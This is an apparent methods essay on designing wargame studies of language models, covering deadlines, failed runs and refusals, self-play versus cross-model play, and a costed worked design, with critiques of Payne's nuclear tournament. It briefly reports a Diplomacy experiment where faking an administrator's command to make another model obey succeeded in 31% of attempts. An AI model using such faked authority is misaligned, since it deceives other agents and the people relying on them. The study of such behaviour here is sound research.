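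The wording of the messages mattered as much as the information in them. A reminder to "act with urgency" that gave no time produced more deals than the countdown did. Repeating the original limit in every message helped much less than the countdown. Telling the model to work out the remaining time raised GPT-5.1's deal rate from 2% to 36%, but did not help the smaller GPT-5-mini.

A wargame study should therefore report whether players are told the deadline once or see a countdown every turn. It should also include a version with urgent language but no deadline. This control is especially important for Payne's first-strike briefing, which combines urgent language with a time limit.

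The effect of a deadline also depends on what happens when it passes. In the negotiations, both sides lost the deal if time ran out, so time pressure encouraged agreement. In Payne's games, the side with more territory at the deadline won, so a losing player had a strong reason to escalate. A deadline after which both sides lose the strait might well make the same models more conciliatory. A study can support the general claim that deadlines make models escalate only if it includes deadlines with different consequences.

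### Games of different lengths

Payne's games averaged 21.6 turns without a scenario deadline and 11.1 turns with one. Longer games give players more chances to use nuclear weapons, so a player with a constant 5% chance of using them each turn would do so in about 43% of 11-turn games and 68% of 22-turn games.

This bias works against Payne's finding and so cannot explain it, because GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons more often in the shorter games. GPT-5.2 played about 280 turns in the tournament. If its eight deadline games had the average length, about 90 of those turns were played with a deadline and about 190 without. It crossed the nuclear threshold in all eight deadline games and in one of its six other games. That is roughly one crossing per 11 turns with a deadline and one per 190 without, a wider gap than when crossings are counted per game.

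A rate per turn is still a crude measure, because it hides any difference in risk between turn 2 and the last turn before a deadline. *Time-to-event analysis*, which medical researchers use to study survival, accounts for when events happen. It also accounts for *censored* games, which stop before the event of interest, so that nobody knows what would have happened next.

Suppose researchers run ten games with a ten-turn limit and record the first nuclear strike in each. In two games, the first strike comes on turn 3. The program then crashes in two others. In three more, the first strike comes on turn 6, and the last three reach the limit without a strike.

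| Turn | Games still at risk | First strikes | Share that get past this turn | Estimated share with no strike so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 80% |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3/6 | 80% × 50% = 40% |

The estimated chance of a strike by turn 10 is therefore 60%. Counting the two crashed games as peaceful would give 50%, and leaving them out would give 62.5%. The 60% figure comes from the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which includes each crashed game up to the point where it crashed and assumes it would have continued like the games still in play. That assumption fails if, for example, the program crashes more often in violent games because their histories are longer.

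The estimate also gives no information about turn 11. Researchers should compare conditions with different limits over a number of turns that all the games could have reached. Payne's shortest deadline is 12 turns, so the share of games with a nuclear strike by turn 12 would be a fairer comparison than the share over whole games.

Some endings, such as peace settlements, are outcomes rather than missing data. Suppose that in another ten games, four end in a peace settlement on turn 5, three turn nuclear on turn 8, and three reach the turn limit. The share that turn nuclear is 30%. Treating the settled games as censored would give 50%, because this assumes that they would have turned nuclear at the same rate as the others if they had continued. Statisticians call such endings *competing events*, and the correct calculation keeps the settled games in the total as games that can no longer turn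 nuclear.

Of Payne's 21 games, 19 ended in a knockout. These games should be treated as finished, not censored, because a player who wins by conventional means on turn 8 will never use a nuclear weapon on turn 9. An enforced deadline also ends the game, because the award made at that point decides the dispute. Games that reach the 40-turn limit are censored, because the limit stops a crisis that is still going on.

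### When players know which turn is the last

Restraint can help a player in a long game because an opponent may return it later. A player who knows that the current turn is the last has less reason to hold back, because the opponent will have no later turn in which to return the restraint. If both players expect this of each other, the same reasoning can apply to the turn before.

Even Payne's "open-ended" games had a known end, since the players knew about the 40-turn maximum. Two of them reached turn 40. In one, Claude announced on that turn that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) but instead threatened to destroy GPT-5.2's cities (850), and the game apparently ended there in a knockout. In the other, GPT-5.2 played itself and stayed restrained to the end. A known last turn therefore did not by itself make GPT-5.2 escalate, at least in a nearly level game.

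Touchent tested only the final round. The briefing says a summit will permanently freeze the situation after the model's move. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear weapon in 93–100% of runs in every scenario and language. In one run where its side was far ahead, it justified the launch partly by saying that the summit would freeze the outcome. No version had more rounds to come, so the experiment cannot show how much the final round contributed to the launches. Every run uses a fixed history, so researchers could easily add this control by keeping the history and telling the model that the summit is five rounds away.

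Researchers can avoid last-turn effects by ending the game at random. If each turn has a 10% chance of being the last, games last ten turns on average, about a third go beyond ten and about an eighth go beyond twenty. The players know the rule but not which turn will be the last. Researchers should draw the stopping turns in advance and use the same ones in every condition, so that no condition gets longer games by chance. A simpler option is to tell the players that the game lasts 30 turns and analyse only the first 20, although players who think far ahead may still adjust to the known end.

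### Failed requests, unreadable answers and refusals

A 16-turn game between two models needs at least 32 successful requests. If 1% of requests fail, about 28% of such games will have at least one failed request. Researchers therefore need to set rules for handling failures before a study starts, and the right rule depends on the cause of the failure.

| Problem | Example | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
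| Failed request | The server does not answer within the time allowed | Resend the same request, up to a fixed number of times |
| Unreadable answer | The reply breaks off, or names an action that is not on the menu | Ask again with a standard correction, and record both replies |
| Refusal | The model declines to advise on a nuclear strike | Record it as a result |
| Program crash | The game stops on turn 9 | Restart from the saved history of turn 8 |

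Resending a request that timed out can bias the results. A model that reasons at length about a dangerous move may exceed the time allowed, and the answer that arrives in time tends to come from a shorter line of reasoning. In Sehgal and colleagues' study of negotiations with real-time deadlines, the small model Qwen3-8B reached a deal in about 31% of negotiations with its reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, it wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning before each message, ran out of time after a few turns and reached a deal in at most 3%. The researchers did not treat this as evidence about the model's sense of time. Unless a wargame is meant to study speed, its deadlines should be set in turns, and each request should have a generous time limit.

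Refusals need a different rule because a refusal is a response from the model. Suppose that a model refuses in 40 of 100 runs, recommends a nuclear launch in 30 and something else in 30. Its launch rate is 30%. Dropping the refusals raises this to 50%, and repeating the question until the model answers has the same effect on average. Touchent's board-game framing avoided refusals, but the resulting launch rates do not show how often each model would recommend a launch when asked directly. Reporting the refusal rate for the direct question alongside them would provide some of that information.

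Readers can sometimes detect missing answers from the reported percentages. With 30 runs per combination, each of Touchent's launch rates should be a multiple of one-thirtieth, such as 77%, 80% or 83%. All the rates for eight of the models fit, but seven of the twelve for Gemini Flash 3 do not, including 79%, 85% and 68%. Touchent probably left out some unusable replies, since 79% would fit 22 launches in 28 runs or 23 in 29. So few missing runs make little difference here, but a table with the number of usable answers would have saved readers from guessing.

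### Why dropping failures distorts comparisons

Failures often depend on what happens in the game, so dropping failed runs can bias the results as well as shrink the sample. Violent games, for example, have longer histories, harder choices and more text that a safety filter might block.

Suppose two models each start a war in 50 of 100 games. Ten of model A's games fail at random, 5 with a war and 5 without, so its war rate among finished games is still 50%. Twenty of model B's 50 games with a war fail because their prompts become too long, but none of its peaceful games fail. Its war rate is then 30 out of 80 finished games, or 37.5%, so B looks more peaceful than A even though both start wars equally often.

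Substituting a default action also biases the results, in a way that depends on the default chosen. If the program enters "wait" whenever a request fails, a model whose requests fail often will look more passive than it is. The other players see the substituted action and respond to it, so deleting it afterwards does not remove its effect on the rest of the game.

### The Greenland Sovereignty Game

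*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* shows how such problems can combine. In its simulation, the Greenland Sovereignty Game, models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds. The 3,840 planned games covered every combination of eight models, three languages, four framings of the dispute and two versions of Russia's role, with 20 seeds for each. The archive holds 3,615 files, including 11 reruns, and the paper describes the remaining 3,604 games as 93.9% of the target.

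The total hides a large imbalance between languages. Each language should have had 1,280 games.

| Language | Planned | Archived | Real | Synthetic | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,280 | 2,572 | 2,185 | 317 | 70 |
| Danish | 1,280 | 526 | 0 | 428 | 98 |
| Chinese | 1,280 | 517 | 0 | 415 | 102 |

The archive has about twice as many English games as planned, but only about 40% of the games planned for Danish and for Chinese. Even if it includes every planned English game, it can cover at most 2,323 of the 3,840 planned games, or 60%.

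The "synthetic" games appear to come from a mock adapter, a program that returns artificial answers so that developers can test their code without calling a model. The paper identifies these games by their replies, which took about 2 milliseconds, while real replies took about 24 seconds and were more than four times as long. Since no Danish or Chinese game could be confirmed as real, the paper limits its main tests to English and treats the comparison of languages as exploratory.

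That was the right decision, but it did not remove all the synthetic data. The English sample has 77,137 observations, which is 2,572 games of 30 choices each, minus 23 choices that the paper excluded because the model ran out of space for its answer. The sample must still include the 317 synthetic English games and the 70 uncertain ones, which together make up 15% of the total.

The study's main finding, that framing the dispute around American coercion raised the share of escalatory actions from 10.7% to 28.6%, would probably hold without the doubtful games. If those games are spread evenly across the framings, the worst case is that every action in them was escalatory under the coercive framing and none was in the baseline. The rates in the remaining games would then be about 16% under the coercive framing and 12.6% in the baseline, so the coercive framing would still have increased escalation,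 though by much less.

The program also replaced every failed request with a bilateral offer, one of the most cooperative actions available. This affected 524 games. The paper reports that between 9.3% and 14.1% of rounds failed, depending on the model, but elsewhere gives a rate of roughly 3% for real English games. At failure rates of 9.3% and 14.1%, two models that both escalate in 30% of their real choices would appear to escalate in 27.2% and 25.8% of their recorded actions, only because one fails more often.

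To check the effect of these substitutions, the paper dropped the 524 games and re-estimated how much weight each model gives to considerations such as material gain and reciprocity. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but 5 of the 40 estimates changed sign, and only 13 had confidence intervals that overlapped the original intervals.

Dropping those 524 games unintentionally raised the synthetic share of the data from about 32% to 38%, because the mock adapter's requests never fail. All the dropped games were in English, so every Danish and Chinese game stayed in.

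One of the paper's headline results depends on this filtered set. The paper reports that the United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 58 of 3,080 games (1.9%), and that only three of the eight models did so. But 49 of those 58 games were in Danish or Chinese, and no game in either language is known to be real. In English, it happened in 9 of 2,037 games (0.4%). DeepSeek V3.2 accounts for 32 of the 58, all with the same sequence of five moves, which the paper calls a stable playbook. At least 23 of those 32 games were not in English, so the playbook may come largely from the mock adapter.

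### Reporting failures and setting bounds

Researchers should report how many games they planned, started and finished in each condition and for each model, and how many failed from each cause. They should also report every retry and substitution, and give the main result with and without the affected games. The program itself should check the speed and length of replies, so that it can stop a study after ten synthetic games instead of a thousand.

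Researchers can also calculate how much the missing games could matter. If a share *f* of games is missing and the rate among the finished ones is *p*, the rate for all games must lie between

(1 − *f*)*p* and (1 − *f*)*p* + *f*.

The lower bound assumes that none of the missing games would have escalated, and the upper bound assumes that all of them would have. The gap between the bounds equals the share of missing games, so a 10% failure rate leaves 10 percentage points of uncertainty even before accounting for chance.

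Suppose researchers start 100 games with a deadline and 100 without. With the deadline, 90 games finish and 60 of those escalate. The 10 unfinished games might or might not have escalated, so the true count is between 60 and 70. Without the deadline, 95 finish and 45 of those escalate, so the count is between 45 and 50. The deadline raised escalation in these games by 10 to 25 percentage points. If the lower figure had been negative, the unfinished games could have reversed the result, and the researchers would need evidence about why those games failed.

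Rerunning the missing games is often better than any calculation, but the reruns should cover all conditions at the same time. When Sehgal and colleagues returned to their negotiations several months later, GPT-5.1's deal rate with a countdown had fallen from 32% to about 23%, although the model's name had not changed. They therefore ran new control games alongside each new treatment. The original provider no longer offered Qwen3-8B, and a replacement service did not reproduce the earlier results, so they excluded those runs and explained why. If they had filled gaps in only one condition, a change in the service could have looked like an effect of the treatment.

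## Should models play copies of themselves or other models?

A wargame study can give a misleading picture of a model because the model's moves depend partly on its opponent. Self-play, in which one model plays every side, shows how a group of identical agents behaves. Cross-model play assigns different models to different sides and shows how a model responds to the particular opponents in the study. Neither measures a fixed trait, and the two can rank the same models in opposite orders.

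### How copies amplify each other

Suppose three invented models choose how severe each action should be by a simple rule. Mirror plays 2 points plus 80% of its opponent's last action. Steady plays 15 points plus 10%, and Hawk plays 60 points plus 20%. After some turns, each pairing settles at a constant level:

| Severity chosen by | Against Mirror | Against Steady | Against Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
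| Mirror | 10 | 15 | 60 |
| Steady | 17 | 17 | 21 |
| Hawk | 72 | 64 | 75 |

Mirror is the most restrained of the three in self-play, but against Hawk it is nearly three times as severe as Steady. Its rule is the same in both games, but it mostly responds in kind, and a copy of itself provokes it very little.

A player that adds a share *r* of its opponent's last action to a baseline *c* settles in self-play at

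*c*/(1 − *r*).

For Mirror this is 2/0.2 = 10, or five times its baseline. If *r* were 100% or more, there would be no such level, and two copies would keep escalating until the game ended.

Self-play also amplifies the effect of whatever the researchers are testing. If a deadline raises Mirror's baseline from 2 to 4, its self-play level rises from 10 to 20. Against an opponent whose moves are fixed in advance, the same deadline adds only 2 points. The larger figure is relevant if both governments rely on Mirror, and the smaller one if only one does and the other side doesn't react. Elbaum and Panter's de-escalation prompt, which more than halved Mistral's escalation score, presumably went to all eight nations at once. One government using it against seven that don't might see a much smaller benefit.

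### Separating the player from the opponent

The *social relations model* splits such results into parts. David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed it in the late 1970s to study how people judge and treat each other. For a wargame, the outcome for player *i* against opponent *j* is

outcome = average + actor effect of *i* + opponent effect of *j* + pair effect of *i* with *j* + error.

The *actor effect* is how severe a player is across all its opponents, compared with the average player. The *opponent effect*, which psychologists call the partner effect, is how severely others treat a player. The *pair effect* is whatever is specific to one player facing one opponent. *The Social Relations Model* (Back and Kenny, 2010) gives the example of Alan smiling at Debby, which may be because he smiles at everyone, because everyone smiles at her, or because he smiles at her in particular.

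In the table above, the overall average is 39. Mirror averages 28, so its actor effect is −11. Players average 52 against Hawk, so Hawk's opponent effect is +13. With these two effects alone, Mirror would play at 39 − 11 + 13 = 41 against Hawk. It actually plays at 60, so the pair effect is +19.

All these effects depend on which models take part. Without Hawk in the study, Mirror averages 12.5 and Steady 17, so Mirror looks more restrained. With Hawk included, Mirror averages 28 and Steady 18, so Steady does. A claim that one model is more aggressive than another therefore needs a description of the opponents.

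A model's opponent can account for much of the variation in its escalation scores. *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (2019) analyses leadership ratings that members of task groups gave each other. The rater accounted for 10% of the variation and the person rated for 47%. If wargames had a similar split, a model's escalation score would depend more on its opponent than on the model itself.

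Designs differ in which effects they can separate:

| Design | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Self-play only | One total per model, which mixes its actor, opponent and pair effects |
| Each model against one fixed opponent | Differences between models when facing that opponent |
| Each model against a panel of fixed opponents | Actor effects relative to the panel, and pair effects if games are repeated |
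| Each model against every other | Actor and opponent effects, and pair effects if games are repeated |
| Each model against every other and itself | All of these, and how far self-play departs from what they predict |

Repeats matter because, as Back and Kenny explain, researchers cannot distinguish a pair effect from chance with only one game per pair. Kenny (1998), in *Social Relations Modeling Information*, also requires at least four members for a design in which everyone meets everyone. Three models that play only each other produce six averages, one for each model against each opponent. Estimating the overall average, the actor effects and the opponent effects uses five of the six degrees of freedom, leaving only one for pair effects.

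Kenny intended the statistical model for outcomes measured on a scale, such as an escalation score. *Dyadic Reciprocity as a Function of Covariates* (2020) describes a version based on proportions for yes-or-no outcomes, such as nuclear use.

The eight-nation study by Rivera and colleagues belongs in the first row of the table. Every nation in a game runs on the same model, so GPT-3.5's high escalation score has at least two possible explanations. It may escalate readily whichever model it faces, or its moves may provoke strong reactions, including from its own copies. A better design would give one nation to the model under study and the other seven to a second model. Five models would give 25 such combinations, including self-play. Running each combination eight times, with the model under study playing a different nation each time, would take 200 games per scenario, compared with 50 in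 the original study.

### Payne's lesson from three self-play games

Payne concludes that "high mutual credibility accelerated rather than deterred conflict". Here credibility means that a player's actions match its announcements and that it carries out its threats. Deterrence theorists often expect credible threats on both sides to keep the peace, so the finding would be important if it held up. The main evidence is a comparison of three self-play games, one per model:

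| Model | Scenario | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear step | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Power transition | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | Alliance test | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Resource race | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The table does not support the conclusion. The shortest and longest games were both between highly credible players. The pair with low credibility took a nuclear step first and finished only two turns after the Claude pair. If credibility affected speed, these games do not show in which direction.

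Even a clearer pattern would have had several possible explanations, because the model, the scenario and the credibility all change from row to row. The resource race also has a 15-turn deadline, which the other two scenarios lack. Credibility depends on how the models play, so researchers cannot treat it as a separate cause. To test its effect, they could script two opponents that take the same actions, one announcing them honestly and the other announcing something milder. If a model escalates sooner against the honest opponent, credibility is the likely reason.

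The measures of speed are also weak. GPT-5.2's "first nuclear step" was only a verbal signal, and neither side went any further. Under Payne's territory rule, the length of a game mainly reflects how much the two sides' actions differ in severity, so two copies could exchange equally severe nuclear strikes for many turns without either winning. The Claude game ended on turn 7 because one copy threatened its opponent's cities (850) while the opponent made a lesser nuclear threat (350).

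Payne's alliance test, which three pairings played once each, gives a better comparison. The most severe action was 850 when Claude played Gemini, 575 when GPT-5.2 played Claude, and 125 when GPT-5.2 played itself. All three games used the same scenario, so the scenario cannot explain these differences. Payne takes them as evidence that the players' characteristics matter more than the structure of the crisis. That may be true, but with one game per pairing, the differences could also be due to chance or to which model played which state.

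The most severe action in a game is also a poor measure of either player's behaviour. GPT-5.2's peak in this scenario was between 125 and 250, so the peak of 575 in its game against Claude must have been Claude's. GPT-5.2 became at most slightly more severe against a more aggressive opponent. Researchers should record each side's actions separately, as Payne did.

### Swapping roles

State A was the aggressor in all of Payne's games. It also had the stronger nuclear forces and a leader described as cautious. The two sides therefore differed in several ways unrelated to the models playing them.

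Payne's argument that the models behaved distinctively whichever state they played does not rule out an effect of the role. The paper does not report how often each model played each state against each opponent, and its accident figures suggest that the role mattered. Only nuclear-level actions can trigger an accident, and State A had 34 of the 46 accidents, which Payne attributes to more frequent nuclear action by the aggressor. Either the role made models more willing to take nuclear action, or the more willing models happened to play State A more often.

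An uneven split of roles can make two identical models appear to behave differently. Suppose playing the aggressor raises any model's average severity score by 20 points, and one model is the aggressor in five of its six games against the other. That model will then score about 13 points higher, since (5/6 − 1/6) × 20 ≈ 13.

When two different models play each other, counterbalancing keeps the effect of the model from being confused with the effect of its role. Each pair plays every scenario twice, swapping states for the second game. State A is still the aggressor in both games, with the same forces and leader, so researchers would also need games in which State B is the aggressor to learn which part of the role matters.

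Self-play's one real advantage here is that any consistent difference between the two sides must come from their roles, since both players are the same model. A few dozen self-play games per model would show how much State A's position affects play before anyone compares different models.

### Fixed opponents

Testing every model against the same opponent is cheaper than having all the models play each other. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, did this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over territory. The model under test always played France, and Devstral-Small, a small open model, played the other six powers. Each model played 20 games, at a cost of $15 to $250.

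The larger models generally scored higher, but many of the confidence intervals overlapped. Each score reflects a model's ability but also how well it plays France and exploits Devstral-Small, and Duffy and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Playing 20 games as each of the seven powers would raise the cost to between $105 and $1,750 per model. Playing three games as each power would keep the cost about the same, and the average would no longer depend on France alone.

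Other results show why one opponent is not enough. Kimi-K2 played aggressively against weak opponents but became "markedly restrained" against stronger ones, so a researcher who used only one kind of opponent would have described it as either aggressive or cautious. In a separate test, models tried to talk their enemies into friendlier relations. Faking an administrator's command that ordered the recipient to obey worked in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for lying. Mistral-Small was the target every time, so the result may reflect a weakness of that model.

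Other Diplomacy studies have used more opponents. *DipLLM* (2025) put one agent against six copies of another and tabulated the scores by agent and opponent, so readers can separate the agent's effect from its opponents'. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested three models, with two others playing the remaining powers.

Opponents can also be simple programs. Mirror would settle at 2 against a program that always plays at 0, and at 42 against one that always plays at 50. Researchers could work out Mirror's baseline and its 80% response from these two results, and so predict how it would play against Hawk. Real models are less regular, but testing them against increasingly severe programs would still show how strongly they react to provocation. The programs never change, so researchers can compare next year's models with this year's even after a supplier has withdrawn the old ones.

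The main drawbacks are that a program cannot negotiate and may be easy to recognise and exploit. A good panel would therefore combine several programs with a few open models that the researchers run themselves and can keep unchanged.

### How the field of opponents changes the result

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used programs as opponents on a large scale. In each round of their repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player either cooperated or defected. Most of their tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten programs and two language models. Each player met every other player, for a total of 276 matches. The more successful players then gained copies at the expense of the less successful ones, and the process ran for five phases. Language models made 31,949 decisions across seven tournaments.

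Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the models' behaviour as "strategic fingerprints". Some contrasts were strong, and Google's model was less cooperative than OpenAI's in all seven tournaments. But the models' behaviour also changed with their opponents. The table compares two tournaments with the same models and the same 10% chance that a match ends after each round. In the first, most opponents were programs. The second began with equal numbers of each of three language models and two programs.

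| | Mostly programs | Mostly language models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | 85% | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini cooperates | 88% | 96% |
| Gemini cooperates just after being exploited | 3% | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini cooperates just after being exploited | 16% | 47% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini cooperated more because it realised that its opponents were not simple automatons. A simpler explanation is that players who return cooperation will cooperate more whenever their opponents do. A program that copies its opponent's last move would cooperate in every round against a cooperative player and almost never against a hostile one, without any understanding of its opponent. This explanation works less well for GPT-4o-mini's increased forgiveness, a measure that already takes the opponent's last move into account. Each tournament ran only once, so chance may also have contributed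 to these changes.

The mix of players also changed during a tournament. When matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini almost always exploited its opponents, and its number of copies grew. By the fourth phase it had 17 of the 24 places, so 16 of each copy's 23 opponents were other copies. GPT-4o-mini had been eliminated after two phases and 194 decisions. Gemini's cooperation rate of 2% and GPT-4o-mini's of 96% therefore come from different mixes of opponents. That difference probably doesn't explain such a wide gap, but it would make a smaller gap hard to interpret.

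Researchers can vary the mix of opponents. *Not Yet* (2026) did this with Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed number of units among several battlefields. In one tournament, people knew they would face some strategies from language models as well as strategies from other people. In another, they knew there would be equal numbers of each. A wargame study could similarly vary the share of hawkish opponents.

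### Ratings and circular results

Tournaments often end with a ranking. The Bradley-Terry model, which is closely related to the Elo ratings used in chess, gives each player a strength *r* and assumes that player *i* beats player *j* with probability

1/(1 + exp(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)).

A single rating per player cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such cycles arise easily in Colonel Blotto. When players divide nine units among three battlefields, 5–4–0 loses to 0–5–4, which loses to 4–0–5, which loses to 5–4–0. A rating would put all three strategies level, although the winner of any match between two of them is certain.

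Payne's head-to-head results look slightly inconsistent with a single rating:

| | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Gemini | 3–0 | 2–1 | 5–1 |
| Claude against GPT-5.2 | 3–0 | 0–3 | 3–3 |
| Gemini against GPT-5.2 | 1–0 | 2–3 | 3–3 |

Claude and Gemini each split their six games against GPT-5.2 evenly, which suggests that they are equally strong, but Claude won five of its six games against Gemini. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry ratings predict about 4.3 wins for Claude over Gemini, and 3.7 wins out of six for the stronger model in each of the other pairings. If these ratings fully explained the results, chance would still produce gaps this large between predicted and actual wins about 30% of the time. There is therefore no good evidence that the results depend on which two models are paired, beyond each model's overall strength.

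A more serious problem with a combined rating is that it mixes games with and without a deadline, which rank the models differently. The order is Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.2 without a deadline and GPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini with one. Each order is consistent on its own, but the combined order of Claude, GPT-5.2, Gemini matches neither, and it would change if Payne had run more games of one kind.

A ranking by average win rate also depends on which models take part. Suppose X beats Y in 60% of games and Z in 70%, and Y beats Z in every game. Y then has the highest average (70% against 65% for X), although it usually loses to X. If Z is removed, X ranks first.

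Ratings also measure winning rather than escalation, and under Payne's territory rule a high rating partly reflects how severe a player's actions were. A study of escalation should compare what players did and separately report who won.

### Does a model recognise itself?

A model may play differently if it knows or guesses that its opponent is a copy. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested the effect of telling models that they were playing themselves. Two models played a 20-round game in which each received 10 points per round and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grew by 60% and the players split it equally. In some games, the prompt described the opponent as another AI agent. In others, it falsely described the opponent as the model itself, although the two players were always different models. Each combination of prompts had 100 games.

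Telling models that they were playing themselves made a considerable difference at first. In one set of games, Qwen3 and its opponent were both instructed to prioritise collective welfare, and Qwen3 contributed 2.8 points less per round when told it was playing itself. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to maximise its own payoff against a cooperative opponent, contributed 3.9 points more. Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round, and stopped asking for reasoning. The differences shrank to 0.1 points for Qwen3 and 0.3 for Claude, and Claude's changed direction. The original effect may have depended on the constant reminders, which Claude sometimes mentioned in its reasoning.

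Models might also recognise a copy from the style of its messages, without being told. Long and Teplica summarise conflicting evidence. One earlier study found that models could distinguish their own text from text by other models and people, while another found no consistent self-recognition.

Wargame researchers can keep the models' names out of the prompts and, after the game, ask a fresh copy of a model whether the opponent's messages look like its own. To separate the effect of playing a copy from the effect of being told so, they could vary the actual opponent and the stated opponent independently, so that a model sometimes plays a copy of itself described as a different model, and sometimes the reverse. They could also have a third model rewrite all messages in one style, although this may change the tone of a threat.

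Unusual behaviour in self-play is not enough to show that a model recognises a copy of itself. The social relations model predicts that Mirror will play at 22 against itself (39 − 11 − 6), but it plays at 10. Mirror's rule ignores who its opponent is, so the whole difference comes from the two copies responding to each other.

### How many games a full design needs

Three models form three pairs. If each pair plays seven scenarios in both role orders, with ten runs of each, the cross-model games number

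3 × 7 × 2 × 10 = 420.

Self-play needs only one role order, because swapping two identical players changes nothing. It adds

3 × 7 × 10 = 210,

for a total of 630 games. At Payne's average of about 16 turns, two players would make roughly 20,000 choices, fewer than the language models made in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, although each choice in a wargame takes much more text.

A full design, in which every model plays itself and every other model, takes 70*n*² games for *n* models, so eight models need 4,480. Testing each model against a panel of five fixed opponents takes 700 games per model. That is more than the full design for three models (2,100 games compared with 630), but fewer from eleven models upwards. The panel also makes it easier to add models later. Adding a ninth model takes 700 games with the panel and 1,190 with the full design.

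Payne's 18 cross-model games could not cover all 42 combinations of three model pairs, seven scenarios and two role orders. Playing each combination once, plus one self-play game per model and scenario, would take 63 games, only three times as many as the original tournament. This would separate the effects of the models from those of their roles and scenarios far better than adding 42 games to the original tournament without a balanced schedule.

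## What would an adequate study look like from start to finish?

Suppose a team wants to test the claim that announcing a deadline makes current models more likely to be the first to use a tactical nuclear weapon. GPT-5.2's results in Payne's tournament fit the claim, but the scenarios with deadlines also had graver stakes. A study of 1,440 games could separate the effects of deadlines and stakes, for about $9,000 in model fees.

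### Turning the claim into something to count

The team counts a game as first use if the tested model chooses to detonate a nuclear weapon on its opponent. On Payne's ladder, four actions qualify (450, 575, 725 and 1000), while the threats at 850 and 950 do not. An all-out attack counts too, because otherwise a model that skipped the tactical strikes and destroyed a capital would look restrained. The program has no accidents, and the opponents can make nuclear threats but cannot strike until the tested model has done so. Any first nuclear strike is therefore the tested model's choice, but the study can't show how models respond to being struck first with nuclear weapons.

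Both conditions have the same stakes and eventual award. The deadline briefing reads "The court will award the strait after turn 16", and the control briefing reads "The court will award the strait after hearing both states". The program stops both games on the same turn, and either side can propose a settlement at any point.

The scenarios represent a population of crises between two nuclear-armed states over something that an outside decision or event will eventually settle. The team writes 24 scenarios to a balanced plan. Trade is at stake in eight, territory in eight and the survival of the state in eight. Eight scenarios end after 12 turns, eight after 16 and eight after 20. The deadline comes from a court, an ultimatum, an election or the start of winter, with six scenarios of each kind. In half the scenarios, the side holding more territory wins what is in dispute, while in the other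 half both sides lose it unless they have reached an agreement.

| Factor | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model | The newest flagship model from each of three companies | 3 |
| Scenario | Balanced as above | 24 |
| Deadline | Announced or not | 2 |
| Role | Challenger or defender | 2 |
| Run | One against each member of a fixed panel of opponents | 5 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 1,440 games, half with a deadline and half without. Every deadline game has a control game with the same model, scenario, role and opponent. Three models are too few to represent all current models, so the conclusion must name the three tested.

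### The pilot

The team first runs a pilot on eight extra scenarios, which it will not use again. Each of the three models plays every scenario twice in each combination of condition and role, for a total of 192 games.

The pilot's most important result is the rate of first use without a deadline. If that rate is already 95%, a deadline can hardly raise it, and the team should change the rules before going further. The pilot also shows how often requests fail and how much text the models produce. To check that the announcement works, the team can ask fresh copies of each model when they expect the crisis to end.

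The team also needs to know how much the effect of a deadline varies between scenarios. Suppose the effects in the eight pilot scenarios have a variance of 0.052. Each effect compares 12 deadline games with 12 control games. At rates of around 30% and 40%, chance contributes (0.21 + 0.24)/12 ≈ 0.037 of that variance. The remaining 0.015 is the estimated variance between scenarios, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

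However, eight scenarios give only a rough estimate. The same data would be compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0 to about 42 points. In Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark, the confidence interval for the effect of added sentences on GPT-5.2 implies a standard deviation between scenarios of about 11.5 points. A planning figure of 12 is therefore reasonable, but the team should also check what happens if it is wrong.

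### Simulating the analysis

Power formulas are hard to use when scenarios, models and opponents all contribute variation. The team can instead write a short program that simulates the data. The program sets the first-use rate at 30% without a deadline and 40% with one, lets the effect vary between scenarios by 12 points, and draws 1,440 yes-or-no results. It then runs the same analysis that the team plans to use on the real games and records whether that analysis detects the effect. After 1,000 repetitions, the share that detected the effect estimates the power to within about 2.5 points. The simulation costs almost nothing because it doesn't use a language model.

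The team should also run the simulation with an average effect of zero. If the analysis reports an effect in much more than 5% of the simulated studies, it is faulty.

A calculation by hand indicates roughly what the simulation should find. Each scenario has 30 games per condition, so the average effect has a standard error of

√[(0.12² + 0.45/30)/24] ≈ 0.035.

That gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 10 points. If the effect were the same in every scenario, the study could detect an effect of about 7 points. If it varied by 20 points across scenarios, the study could detect only an effect of about 14 points, and the team would need about 45 scenarios to detect one of 10. For any one model, which plays a third of the games, the smallest detectable effect is about 15 points.

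### What it costs

Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words in 21 games, or about 37,000 per game. Anthropic's *Pricing* (2026) equates one token with about 0.75 words, so a game comes to about 50,000 tokens. The tested model plays only one side, so it writes about 25,000 tokens per game.

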